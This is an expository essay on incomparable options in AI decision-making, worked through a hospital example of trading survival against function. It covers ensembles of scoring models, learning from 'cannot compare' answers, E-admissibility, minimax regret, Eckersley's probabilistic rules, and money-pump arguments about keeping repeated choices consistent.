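The blockage problem is the most serious, because it would remain even if the experts agreed and the data were perfect. The untrustworthiness problem is weaker. Wang himself notes that people have long accepted ordinary software that can't identify hard choices. A program could also warn that a choice is hard and then pick exactly as before, which might lead people to trust it more than they should.

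### Wang's ensemble

Wang proposes an *ensemble*, a set of scoring models that weight the objectives slightly differently. If all the models give the same option the highest score, the agent prefers that option. If the top-scoring option varies between models, the agent treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury.

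Applied to the hospital, an ensemble might contain one model that gives survival a weight of 0.4 and another that gives it 0.6.

| Comparison | Scores at 0.4 | Scores at 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 and 6.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | Incomparable |
| A-minus and B | 3.6 and 6.0 | 5.4 and 4.0 | Incomparable |
| A and A-minus | 4.0 and 3.6 | 6.0 and 5.4 | A is better |
| (10, 9) and (0, 10) | 9.4 and 6.0 | 9.6 and 4.0 | (10, 9) is better |

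The ensemble improves on both common tools. It leaves A and B unranked, and it passes the small-improvement test because replacing A with A-minus doesn't produce agreement. Unlike the hospital's original rule, it also ranks (10, 9) above (0, 10).

The result depends heavily on the range of weights. With weights of 0.49 and 0.51, A and B are still incomparable, but B scores higher than A-minus in both models. A designer who doesn't justify the range has only moved the arbitrary choice to an earlier stage. Still, a range is easier to defend than a single number, because reviewers need only agree on which weights are unreasonable.

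The hospital's ensemble also can't rate two treatments as equally good if their scores differ on either criterion, even if every doctor thinks they are equally good. This is because two weighted sums with different weights can both produce a tie only if the options have identical scores on both criteria.

It is also impossible to tell from disagreement alone why the models disagree. Wang intends each model to represent a permissible weighting, and distinguishes this from methods that assume an unknown correct one. But models trained on too little data may disagree because they have learned badly. Wang presents the ensemble as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

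### How forced answers create a false ranking

Many datasets never record that a person found two options incomparable. For example, developers who train a language model on human preferences commonly show a person two answers and require her to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person forced to choose between incomparable options can look like someone who makes random mistakes.

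In their model, the person judges options by two *utilities*, or numerical measures of how good an option is. When one option is higher on both, she always picks it. When the utilities conflict and she has to answer anyway, she gives the first utility a weight w and the second a weight 1 − w. Her weight varies a little from one question to the next, around a usual value t. The probability that she picks x over y is then approximately

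Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|] ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's leads over y on the two utilities, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead of zero into a probability of one half. The term τ measures how much her weight varies and equals the square root of t(1 − t)/s, so a larger s means a steadier weight.

Suppose a doctor's usual weight on survival is 0.52 and s is 100, so τ is about 0.05. If she answers each question many times, the formula gives these results.

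| Forced question | How often she picks the first treatment |
|---|---|
| A or B | 66% |
| A-minus or B | 45% |
| A or A-minus | Almost always |

The formula has the same form as a standard model of a person who has one utility and makes random errors, except that here the errors are larger when the two utilities conflict. A program that fits one score to each treatment would rank A first, B second and A-minus third, and treat the doctor's reversals as errors.

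The proof assumes that the weight varies only slightly and that people resolve conflicts by weighting. Benavoli and colleagues cite other ways of choosing that have a similar effect. They also show that, in their model, handing the decision back to the person is then never the best option for a machine that is certain of her preferences.

The paper calls the current procedure for aligning AI systems "flawed from the start", but its proof doesn't establish how much harm the flaw does. The fitted ranking is a fair summary of the doctor's view if she would defend 0.52 as her considered weight, but if she has never thought about that number, the program has turned her habit into a policy.

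Asking the doctor the same questions repeatedly can expose the problem. If she had one utility and made errors of the same typical size on every question, the first two percentages in the table would imply that she picks A over A-minus only about 70% of the time, but she almost always picks A. Reversals that cluster where criteria conflict may therefore indicate incomparability, though they could also mean that those comparisons are harder to make accurately.

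### Learning from "cannot compare"

An alternative is to let people decline to rank a pair and to record that answer. Benavoli and colleagues tested this by simulating a person with two hidden utilities, who kept both options whenever neither scored higher on both utilities. From 100 choices among 60 options, the program learned two utilities that closely matched the hidden ones, apart from differences in scale that don't affect any choice.

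This qualifies Wang's diagnosis. A program can learn to mark pairs as incomparable if its data include such pairs and its model has more than one utility. The utilities could be survival and function themselves, or two weighted sums of them. With weighted sums, the program would have learned an ensemble from people's answers instead of having an engineer pick the weights.

Drago and colleagues study a similar method with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They show that, under their model of how people answer, a program with unlimited data could identify two objectives, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. If there are three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

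Fitting such a model is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that any model that meets their basic requirements loses convexity, a mathematical property that guarantees a search won't stop at a poor solution. They found a way around this for two objectives but not for three. The hospital's two criteria therefore make it an easier case, and a system with ten criteria would need more than these four answers.

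A questionnaire can ask the small-improvement questions in ordinary language and leave the classification to the analyst, so respondents don't need to understand incommensurability. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" answer would work, because most people don't know the concept and may not reliably distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty. Relying on a few trained experts would make the answers less representative.

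### Experiments that let people defer

Drago and colleagues cite behavioural studies of people who could put off a choice. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people defer more often when the options conflict more, and Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are similarly attractive. A high rate of deferral therefore doesn't by itself show whether people's values conflict or the options are nearly equal.

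In a 2022 study, Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who could defer with people who had to choose. Those who could defer made more consistent choices. A model with incomplete preferences also gave a better joint explanation of their choices and deferrals than the standard model of rational choice did.

The second finding is stronger evidence of incomplete preferences. The first, greater consistency, could arise because people skip questions that confuse them, whatever the reason for the confusion. It is still useful to someone collecting data, because it suggests that forced answers add inconsistency to the record.

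### What to look for in a form or dataset

A reviewer should start with the answers that the form allows. If people can only pick one of two options, the data can't show whether any pair was incomparable. A single "no preference" button is better but mixes indifference with conflict and missing information. A more useful form would offer these answers:

- The first is better.
- The second is better.
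- They are equally good, so a small improvement to either would decide it.
- I can't rank them, and a small improvement to either would not decide it.
- I need more information.

People may misjudge how they would respond to an improvement, so the form should sometimes show them the improved option and ask. It should also say which criteria count and give everyone the same figures. Testing every pair takes a lot of work, since 20 options make 190 pairs, but the designer can skip pairs in which one option is at least as good as the other on every criterion.

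A reviewer should next check how developers processed the answers. According to Drago and colleagues, developers often record a tie as half a preference for each option. Developers also tend to discard the pairs that people declined to rank, so the reviewer should ask how many pairs they discarded and which criteria conflicted in those pairs. If most of them set survival against function, the remaining data contain little information about the trade-off that matters most.

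The dataset should also identify which answers came from the same person, even if it hides names. Suppose one doctor always picks A over B and another always picks B. Their pooled answers split evenly, as they would if both doctors were torn, but each has a firm view and they disagree. Asking the same person some questions twice, with the options in a different order, helps to tell these cases apart and shows whether the order affects the answers.

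Finally, the reviewer should check whether the trained model can return "unranked". It can't if the developers fit a single score to each option, however carefully the form was designed.

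## Narrowing the options and picking one

A program that can return "unranked" still has to output one treatment. Its designer can first state which weightings are admissible, then discard every dominated option, and finally pick from what remains.

### Representing the ranking by a set of weightings

Wang's ensemble ranks one option above another only when all its scoring models agree. Economists have proved that a wide class of incomplete rankings can take this form. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) represents rankings that are "not too incomplete" by giving each option a list of scores instead of one. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok) proves a similar result for lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

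Their theorem keeps the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness. The ranking must be transitive. It must satisfy *independence*, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare. It must also be *continuous*, so that a comparison that holds all the way along a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. There is then a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

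p ≥ q if and only if Σ p(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)·u(x) for every u in U.

If U contains a single function, the ranking is complete. If two functions in U disagree about a pair, the pair is incomparable.

In the hospital's case, each scoring function is a weighted sum with its own weight w on survival. One treatment is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high at every admissible weight, and it is better if it also scores higher at one or more. When every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible, this reproduces the hospital's original rule, because w = 1 compares survival alone and w = 0 compares function alone. With a narrower range, the program can rank more pairs. To compare two treatments, it only has to check the two ends of the range, because the gap between their scores changes linearly with w.

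The theorem doesn't tell a designer which functions belong in the set, and they need not be weighted sums.

### Why dominated options should go first

A program that picks an admissible weight and returns the highest-scoring treatment can return a dominated option. Suppose the hospital has B, which scores (0, 10), and a new treatment that scores (5, 10). The new treatment is better, but the two tie at w = 0, so a program using that weight might return B. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that the theorem of Dubra and colleagues typically yields some functions of this kind, which don't respect strict preferences.

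Discarding B first avoids the mistake. So does excluding the extreme weights, because the new treatment scores higher than B at any weight from 0.1 to 0.9. But excluding extreme weights works only for programs that pick by score. A program that picks at random from the full list, or uses a default based on the list's order, could still return A-minus.

### A balanced option that is never best

Now add a treatment C that scores (4, 4), and allow any weight from 0 to 1.

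| Weight on survival | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

C is undominated because it scores higher than A when w is below 0.4 and higher than B when w is above 0.6. But C is never best, because either A or B scores at least 5 at every weight.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping only the options that are best under at least one admissible way of evaluating them. Decision theorists call this *E-admissibility*. Levi's rule keeps A and B and drops C.

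*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) gives an example with the same structure, with an uncertain probability in place of the weight. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. All three options are undominated, but Levi's rule drops the sure 0.4.

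They also prove a theorem that supports dropping any option that is never best. If the set of probabilities includes its boundary, some mixture of the other options has a higher expected value than that option at every probability in the set. For the hospital, the mixture could be a coin toss between A and B. Its expected score is half of 10w plus half of 10(1 − w), which is 5 at every weight, compared with 4 for C.

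The dispute about C depends partly on whether the hospital would accept the coin toss as an option. If it would, the coin toss is better than C at every weight, so C fails the test of undominatedness too. If it would not, no available option is better than C at every weight.

There is good reason to hesitate before tossing a coin, because the toss can be worse for a patient than its average score suggests. If survival scores are proportional to the chance of living, a coin toss between scores of 10 and 0 gives the patient the same chance of living as a score of 5. But if the scores measure function, an even chance of full independence or permanent disability may be worse than a moderate disability, even though both have an average score of 5.

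A designer who takes that view can add a scoring that penalises very low results to the admissible set, such as the sum of the square roots of the two scores. This scoring gives C a total of 4 and gives A and B about 3.16 each, so Levi's rule keeps C because it is best under one admissible scoring. If the designer admits only weighted sums, the rule drops C.

In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2023) propose a compromise in which the designer sets how far an undominated option may fall short of Levi's test. C comes closest to passing at equal weights, where it scores one point less than A and B.

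### What the cautious rules guard against

The *worst-case rule* takes each option's lowest score under any admissible weight and selects the option whose lowest score is highest. The *minimax-regret rule* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option scores below the best option at a given weight. At w = 0, for example, B scores 10 and C scores 4, so C's regret is 6.

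| Treatment | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, at w = 0 | 10, at w = 0 |
| B | 0, at w = 1 | 10, at w = 1 |
| C | 4, at every weight | 6, at w = 0 and w = 1 |

Both rules select C, the treatment that Levi's rule drops. The best argument for C is that it may be a fair compromise. A doctor who gives survival a weight of 0.7 ranks A first, C second and B last, and one who gives it 0.3 ranks B first, C second and A last. But a doctor who gives it a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 ranks C last.

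These rules guard against uncertainty about the weights, but they may still put the patient in danger. Suppose a survival score below 5 means a serious risk of death. Only A then avoids that risk. The worst-case rule still selects C, because it compares 4 with 0 and ignores the threshold. To prevent this, a designer needs to set a minimum survival score and exclude any treatment below it before applying the rule.

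The result also depends on where the range of weights ends. If the range is 0.39 to 0.61, the scores of A and B can fall to 3.9 and both cautious rules select C. If it is 0.41 to 0.59, A and B never score below 4.1, so C is dominated. Few designers could justify choosing the first range over the second.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose the hospital has only two treatments, D at (6, 3) and E at (3, 5). The largest regret is 2 for D and 3 for E, so the rule selects D. If B becomes available at (0, 10), the largest regrets become 7 for D, 5 for E and 6 for B, so the rule selects E. The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem, because an option's lowest score doesn't depend on the other options.

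Eckersley mentions *softmin*, a softer version of the worst-case idea that gives priority to whichever objective is doing worst but still responds somewhat to gains in the others. He objects that it still requires exchange rates between objectives. In the hospital's case, someone has to decide which survival score is as bad as a function score of 4.

### Weights, priorities, draws, defaults and searches

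Eckersley lists several ways a system with a partially ordered objective can act when no action is best, including doing nothing, choosing randomly, searching for a clearly better action, treating the actions as equal, and asking a person. He writes that "none of these options are ideal", though some will be workable in a given application. He doesn't compare them in detail.

Anyone can inspect a fixed weight and reproduce the result. If a hospital publishes a weight of 0.52 on survival, a patient can check why the program returned A and argue that the number is wrong. The exact number is arbitrary, since the reasons that support 0.52 usually support 0.48 as well, which would return B. Fixed weights are unsafe when a gain on one criterion can offset a grave loss on another. For example, a weight of 0.4 returns B despite its survival score of 0. No weight makes a weighted sum return C, so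 the method excludes some balanced options before anyone discusses the number.

Strict priority avoids exchange rates by comparing survival first and function only if survival is tied. This suits a requirement that nothing should outweigh. Benavoli and colleagues use it for an instruction to shut down, so that no amount of success at a task can justify a machine in evading the instruction. Strict priority is much harder to defend for treatments, because it ranks a treatment that scores 10 on survival and 0 on function above one that scores 9.99 and 10. It gives up all later function for a gain in survival that is probably smaller than the error in the estimate.

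One fix is to treat small differences in survival as ties, but this can create a cycle. Suppose options are scored as (survival, function) and survival differences of less than one point count as ties. Then (9.2, 5) beats (10, 0) and (8.4, 10) beats (9.2, 5), both on function, but (10, 0) beats (8.4, 10) on survival. Rounding every survival score to a whole number avoids the cycle, but it puts 9.4 and 9.6 on different sides of an arbitrary cutoff.

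A random draw is openly arbitrary, but the choice of which options to put on the list is also arbitrary, and less visibly so. Wang notes that a draw is fast, takes few resources and may be fairer, a question best considered with repeated choices. With A and B on the list, a survival-heavy treatment has an even chance. If someone adds a slight variant of A that scores (9.8, 0.3), which is also undominated, the chance rises to two in three. A draw is unsafe whenever any option on the list is unsafe, because the program will eventually pick it.

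A default can be better than a random draw if somebody chose it for a reason. For instance, keeping a patient on the current treatment may leave other options open. But a default is arbitrary when it is the first item on a list, and doing nothing is unsafe for a patient whose condition is getting worse.

Further search is the only one of these methods that might remove the conflict. How good the new option must be depends on which weights are admissible. If all weights from 0 to 1 are admissible, a treatment has to score 10 on both criteria to be at least as good as both A and B. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, a treatment that scores 6 on each criterion is better than both. A search may also make the problem worse by finding more undominated options. The stopping point is arbitrary unless it reflects what is lost by waiting, and searching is unsafe if the delay does harm.

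### Eckersley's probabilistic rules

Eckersley's second model, which assigns probabilities to complete orderings, allows two other rules. The *drawing rule* discards options that are too unlikely to be best and draws one of the rest at random, giving likelier options a larger chance. The *margin rule* picks the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. Otherwise, the system requests supervision.

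Suppose the hospital believes the right weight on survival is between 0.3 and 0.8 and treats every value in that range as equally likely. A is best when the weight is above 0.5, so it has a 60% probability of being best. B has a 40% probability and C has none.

| Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing rule | Discard options below 25% | A in 60% of cases, B in 40% |
| Drawing rule | Discard options below 45% | Always A |
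| Margin rule | Lead of 10 points required | A |
| Margin rule | Lead of 30 points required | Ask for supervision |

Eckersley argues that a program that picks at random from reasonably well-supported actions will at least not systematically favour some objectives over others when it violates ethical principles. He thinks this is closer to how wise and cautious people respond to moral dilemmas. He compares the rule to "quantilized" decision rules, which draw from a group of good actions instead of always taking the top one, and to a learning method that experiments with new actions except in situations marked as critical. The cut-off makes such marking unnecessary because it applies in every situation, as if any of them could be critical.

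That protection is limited because both rules depend only on how likely an option is to be best, not on how bad it is otherwise. In the first row of the table, the program returns B for two patients in five, even if B carries a serious risk of death. The margin rule is safer because it can stop and ask, but only if somebody is available to answer, and an option with a large lead can still be dangerous.

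The probabilities can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The hospital could express the same range of weights as an exchange rate, the number of points of function that one point of survival is worth, which would run from about 0.43 to 4. If every exchange rate in that range is equally likely, the probability that A is best is 84% instead of 60%. Jansen and colleagues measure how firmly an option passes Levi's test by the size of the set of probabilities under which it is best. A designer who applied that idea to weights would also have to choose a scale.

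Adding a near-copy of an option can change the outcome here too. If the hospital adds the variant of A that scores (9.8, 0.3), the probabilities of being best become about 40% for A, 39.5% for B and 20.5% for the variant. The conflict between survival and function is the same, but A's lead over B falls from 20 percentage points to half a point, so a margin rule that requires 10 points stops returning A and triggers a request for help.

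Finally, whether either rule is reasonable depends on what the percentages measure. Eckersley suggests training the model on the judgments of many people. If 60% of them favour A, the drawing rule works like a lottery weighted by votes, and the margin rule works like a vote that needs a clear majority. Either may be a reasonable way to settle a disagreement between people. But if each person is torn between the options, the 60% may only record which way people leaned when they had to answer.

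### Testing the picking rule

A reviewer can test most of these methods by rerunning old cases with small changes that should not matter. This requires a log of each case's undominated options, the rule and its settings, and the option returned. For random draws, the log should also include the odds.

| Method | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Move each weight by 0.02 | Many outputs change |
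| Strict priority | Find the cases in which the second criterion decided | There are almost none, or tiny gains outweighed large losses |
| Random draw | Add a near-copy of one option | The odds move towards that kind of option |
| Default | Reorder or rename the options | The output changes |
| Worst-case rule | Narrow the range of weights slightly | The output jumps to a very different option |
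| Minimax regret | Remove an option that the rule did not select | The output changes |
| Further search | Double the time limit | The output changes, or the list of undominated options keeps growing |
| Drawing rule | Move the cut-off slightly | An option goes from frequent to never returned |
| Margin rule | Add a near-copy of the leading option | Requests for supervision rise sharply |

A few changes are unavoidable, since any rule with a threshold will treat some nearly identical cases differently. The reviewer should check how many cases change and what those patients stand to lose. It is a minor concern if a program switches between two similar painkillers when a weight moves by 0.02, but if it switches between A and B, the weight needs a stronger justification.

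Passing a test doesn't make a rule safe. A program that always returns B will pass every test of stability.

### Picking, choosing and settling a hard choice

In their 1977 essay "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking an option from choosing one. Someone *chooses* when they have a reason to take that option over the others, and *picks* when they have no such reason but take one anyway.

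A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup is picking, and loses nothing by it. Picking between A and B is less comfortable, because there are strong reasons on both sides and the patient loses something either way. The output alone doesn't show whether A was chosen or picked. A hospital chooses A when it applies a policy of putting survival first that it has defended, while a program that returns A because it comes first alphabetically is picking.

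Philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable to pick arbitrarily. Wang accepts tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but reports that Chang would find something objectionable in it, because she thinks it is never intrinsically permissible to choose arbitrarily between options that are on a par.

Wang adds that a person can *resolve* a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option, even though they learn no new facts. If Sartre's student had decided in this way to join the Free French, he would have changed his priorities and, in Wang's words, "remade himself". A coin toss could also have led him to join, but it would not have given him a preference.

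Wang's *Resolution Problem* is that AI agents can pick between incomparable options but can't resolve the incomparability. If a program correctly finds A and B incomparable given its objectives, more computation on the same facts won't change the result. With the facts unchanged, the program could come to prefer A only by revising its objectives. Wang argues that no known technology lets a machine do this as people do. Some systems can modify their own rewards to a limited extent, but only under learning rules that people wrote for their own purposes.

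Wang admits that he can't prove that no such technology exists and relies on expert opinion. His argument also depends on how much independence resolving requires. A program that adjusted its weights by a procedure its designers wrote might form a new preference. Wang would not count this as resolving in the human sense, because the procedure serves someone else's aims, though that may be an advantage for a hospital.

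Even if machines could resolve hard choices, there are objections to letting them:

- A system that can revise its aims may adopt aims that people don't share. Resolving requires only limited revision, but Wang thinks the line between that and full autonomy may be hard to draw.
- People may be entitled to keep some decisions about values for themselves, even if a machine is able to make them.
- Many AI decisions are already hard to explain. If a system's objectives also change, it will be harder to find out which objectives led to a particular decision.

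Wang sees a case for taking the risk only where asking a person is impractical and picking is inappropriate. He suggests that picking might be inappropriate partly because of accountability, since a random draw breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does. If people ever held machines responsible for hard choices, the machines would have to resolve those choices. Wang calls that condition "a big 'if'" and gives no overall verdict. The argument is weak for present systems, because the people who decided to use a random draw are still responsible for it.

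People can also deliberate before the program runs. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how far donated livers should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives the sickest patients more equal access across the country, but longer transport raises the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers used historical US records to simulate hundreds of policies, including one that ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. They reported each policy's results, such as total deaths and differences in access between regions. They discarded the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

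Once the policymakers have chosen a policy, the program ranks the patients for each liver by a fixed rule. This doesn't resolve the conflict between preventing deaths and reducing inequality, but an engineer no longer sets the distance penalty for convenience. The policymakers set it after seeing the likely deaths and inequalities under each policy, and they can change it if the results are worse than the simulation predicted.

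## Keeping repeated choices consistent

A program can choose acceptably in every case and still treat a patient badly over time. Even if no option available today is better than the one it picks, that option may be worse than one that was available yesterday.

### From A to A-minus in two permitted steps

Suppose a patient is on treatment A (10, 0). The surgical ward can keep her on A or switch her to B (0, 10). If she switches, the rehabilitation ward, which doesn't stock A, can keep her on B or switch her to A-minus (9, 0). Neither ward picks an option that is worse than another on its own list, but if she switches twice, she ends up on A-minus when she could have stayed on A.

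If each ward tosses a fair coin, she stays on A with probability 1/2, ends on B with probability 1/4 and ends on A-minus with probability 1/4. The probability of ending on something worse than A rises with more offers. Suppose she can always switch from any version of A to B, and from B to a version of A one point worse than her last one. After ten offers, that probability is 511/1,024, or almost one half.

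A fixed tie-break can do more harm than a coin flip. If the brand names of A, B and A-minus begin with G, F and E, a program that picks the first name alphabetically will move every patient from A to B and then to A-minus. A fixed weight between 0 and 1 avoids this, though it may have other faults. The program would make both switches only if B scored at least as high as A and A-minus scored at least as high as B, which is impossible because A-minus always scores lower than A.

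### The money-pump argument

A *money pump* is a series of trades in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that the preferences behind such trades are irrational. Gustafsson (2022) applies this argument to incomplete preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

The two-step sequence isn't enough for his purpose because nothing forces the patient to switch twice, so he builds a longer one using these premises.

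| Premise | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Insensitivity to small losses | If two options are incomparable, at least one of them can get slightly worse and they will still be incomparable |
| Symmetry | If the gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives one on the other |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free |
| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to knowingly pass up an option and then take a slightly worse version of it |
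| Rational decomposition | If a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the person's beliefs or preferences already were |
| Separability | Only the options still available matter to a choice |
| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person in fact does later |
| Backward induction | A rational person predicts her later choices and takes them into account |
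| Possibility | Someone could face the sequence described below |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in all situations |

Gustafsson first derives a rule of caution. Going from A to B to A-minus is irrational, so one of the two steps must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then A is no longer available and A-minus is no worse than B. The first step is therefore irrational, even if the person then keeps B. The rule is that someone who can have an option now should not give it up for a later choice that might leave her with a slightly worse version and can't leave her with anything better.

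This rule protects her in the two-step sequence but leads to a bad outcome in the next one. She starts with A. A-minus-minus scores (8, 0) and B-minus scores (0, 9).

| Step | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She gets A-minus | She goes to step 2 |
| 2 | She gets A-minus-minus | She goes to step 3 |
| 3 | She gets B | She goes to step 4 |
| 4 | She gets B-minus | She keeps A |

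At step 4 she might accept or refuse, since A and B-minus are incomparable. Refusing at step 3 could therefore leave her with B-minus, so if she is cautious she accepts B. Step 2 is then a choice between A-minus-minus and B, which are also incomparable, so again she might accept or refuse. Refusing at step 1 could therefore leave her with A-minus-minus, so if she is cautious she accepts A-minus. She gives up a point of survival, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

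The argument is valid, but *There are no coherence theorems* points out that conclusions like this one are not theorems, since they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. The most doubtful is Separability, which rules out the obvious solution of planning to keep A and then following the plan. Gustafsson objects that the only reason to avoid B-minus at step 4 was that B was better, and B is now a sunk cost because it is no longer available.

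That objection is weaker for a hospital than for a philosopher asking what is rational at each moment, because the hospital cares about the patient's whole course of treatment and can program a rule that takes past options into account. Gustafsson also says he doesn't assume such sequences are likely to arise, but a designer needs to know how often they do.

Wlodek Rabinowicz questions rational decomposition with an example that can be applied to an ensemble of weightings. At a weight of 0.4 on survival, B ranks above A, and at 0.6, A-minus ranks above B. One admissible weighting therefore supports switching from A to B, and another supports switching from B to A-minus, but none supports ending with A-minus instead of A. Gustafsson replies that the example assumes a person who doesn't look ahead, but separate wards often don't look ahead.

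### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

The simplest remedy is to refuse any option that is worse than one turned down earlier. Under this rule, a patient who gave up A for B may stay on B but may not move to A-minus. In the four-step sequence, someone who refuses B at step 3 must also refuse B-minus at step 4, so she keeps A. Since she can rely on this at step 3, she has no reason to accept a loss at step 1.

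Petersen (2023) develops a more general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, under which the agent evaluates whole plans instead of single options. At each point, the agent takes the plans that are still acceptable, rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point, and follows one of the rest. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, because it only chooses among plans that are already acceptable.

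Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows all its future options never ends up with something worse than it could have had. The result also holds with chance events, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version of the rule that works backwards from the last choice doesn't need that condition. Discarding dominated options in the usual way doesn't guarantee the same result, even when working backwards, unless the agent also applies the extra tie-break.

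Petersen was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences lead to a dominated strategy. Wentworth had earlier taken the opposite view and seen nothing inherently wrong with an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy.

Another worry is that the rule gradually fills in the gaps, until the agent behaves as if its ranking were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He also proves that when an agent meets options it had never considered, the gaps fill in only up to a limit, which depends on how many mutually incomparable options there are. A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*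 objects that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning it completes the preferences at the first step.

The hospital's rule keeps A and B unranked for the next patient, but it moves the arbitrary choice for each patient to admission, when the program picks a plan. A reviewer should therefore examine that choice most closely.

### What wards, units and offices would need

The refusal rule requires a record of the options that were turned down. A medical record that lists only the treatments given doesn't show whether a patient on B could have had A earlier.

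Following the rule also takes foresight. Suppose a doctor must send a patient to one of two units. Unit 1 stocks A and B-minus, and unit 2 stocks B and A-minus. Staff at unit 1 should avoid B-minus because the patient could have had B at unit 2, but they can know this only if they know what unit 2 stocks.

| Setting | Memory | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Wards in one hospital | Feasible if the shared record includes rejected options | Partial, because a patient's condition may change |
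| Military units that may lose contact | Limited to what each unit has received | Poor once the situation changes |
| Offices in different agencies | Feasible only if the agencies can share files | Good if each office publishes its rules |

Even with full records, a strict version of the rule can forbid every available option. Suppose the program turns down A and B in favour of C, which scores (4, 4), and the manufacturer then withdraws C. If only A-minus and B-minus are left, the rule forbids both, because each is worse than an option the program turned down. The rule should therefore ignore past options whose loss nobody could have foreseen.

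The rule can also treat two patients differently when their present situations are identical. Suppose both are on B and A-minus is available to both. The rule forbids switching to A-minus only for the patient who once turned down A, and a hospital may find that hard to explain to them.

An office with no access to past cases can use a simpler rule and switch only to an option that is better than the current one. Nobody then ends up worse off than they started, but they may miss some gains. A patient on A-minus who could reach A only through B would stay on A-minus, because B is not better than A-minus. The office can avoid losses by knowing only what the patient has now, but to secure every available gain it would have to know which options come next.

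### Hare's puzzle

A single choice can raise a similar problem if the chooser can't see the options. Hare introduced one such puzzle in *Take the sugar* (2010), and Doody retells it in *Hard Choices Made Harder* with two opaque boxes and a fair coin.

In a hospital version, the program must enrol a patient in one of two schemes, and the coin toss has already determined which treatment each scheme gives.

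| Coin | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B |
| Tails | B | A-minus |

Suppose a coin toss settles what each scheme gives. Scheme 1 gives A on heads and B on tails, while scheme 2 gives B on heads and A-minus on tails. Scheme 1 seems better, because both schemes give an even chance of B, but the other half of the time scheme 1 gives A and scheme 2 gives only A-minus. Yet anyone who knew how the coin had landed would rank neither scheme above the other, because B is incomparable with both A and A-minus.

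Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, identify two conflicting principles. *Stochastic dominance* requires a person to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. *Statewise maximality* allows her not to prefer one gamble to another if the other is certain not to give her a worse outcome. They defend the first and reject the second, as does Bader in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Bales, Cohen and Handfield reach the opposite conclusion in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Doody proves that no decision theory can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that each seem plausible.

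Stochastic dominance has a stronger case when a choice is repeated. If the hospital enrols 1,000 patients and tosses a separate coin for each, about half will get B under either scheme. The rest will get A under scheme 1 and A-minus under scheme 2. A program that averages its scores over the coin toss already ranks scheme 1 higher, because at a weight w on survival the average is 5 for scheme 1 and 5 − 0.5w for scheme 2. But a program that compares the schemes separately for heads and tails will leave them unranked, and may then pick scheme 2 for everyone.

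The conflict is harder to dismiss when the outcomes involve several people. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use lotteries over two lives that are incomparable for the person living them. The following example adapts their case to the hospital's treatments.

| | Plan 1, heads | Plan 1, tails | Plan 2, heads | Plan 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
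| First patient | A | B | A-minus | B |
| Second patient | B | A-minus | A-minus | B |

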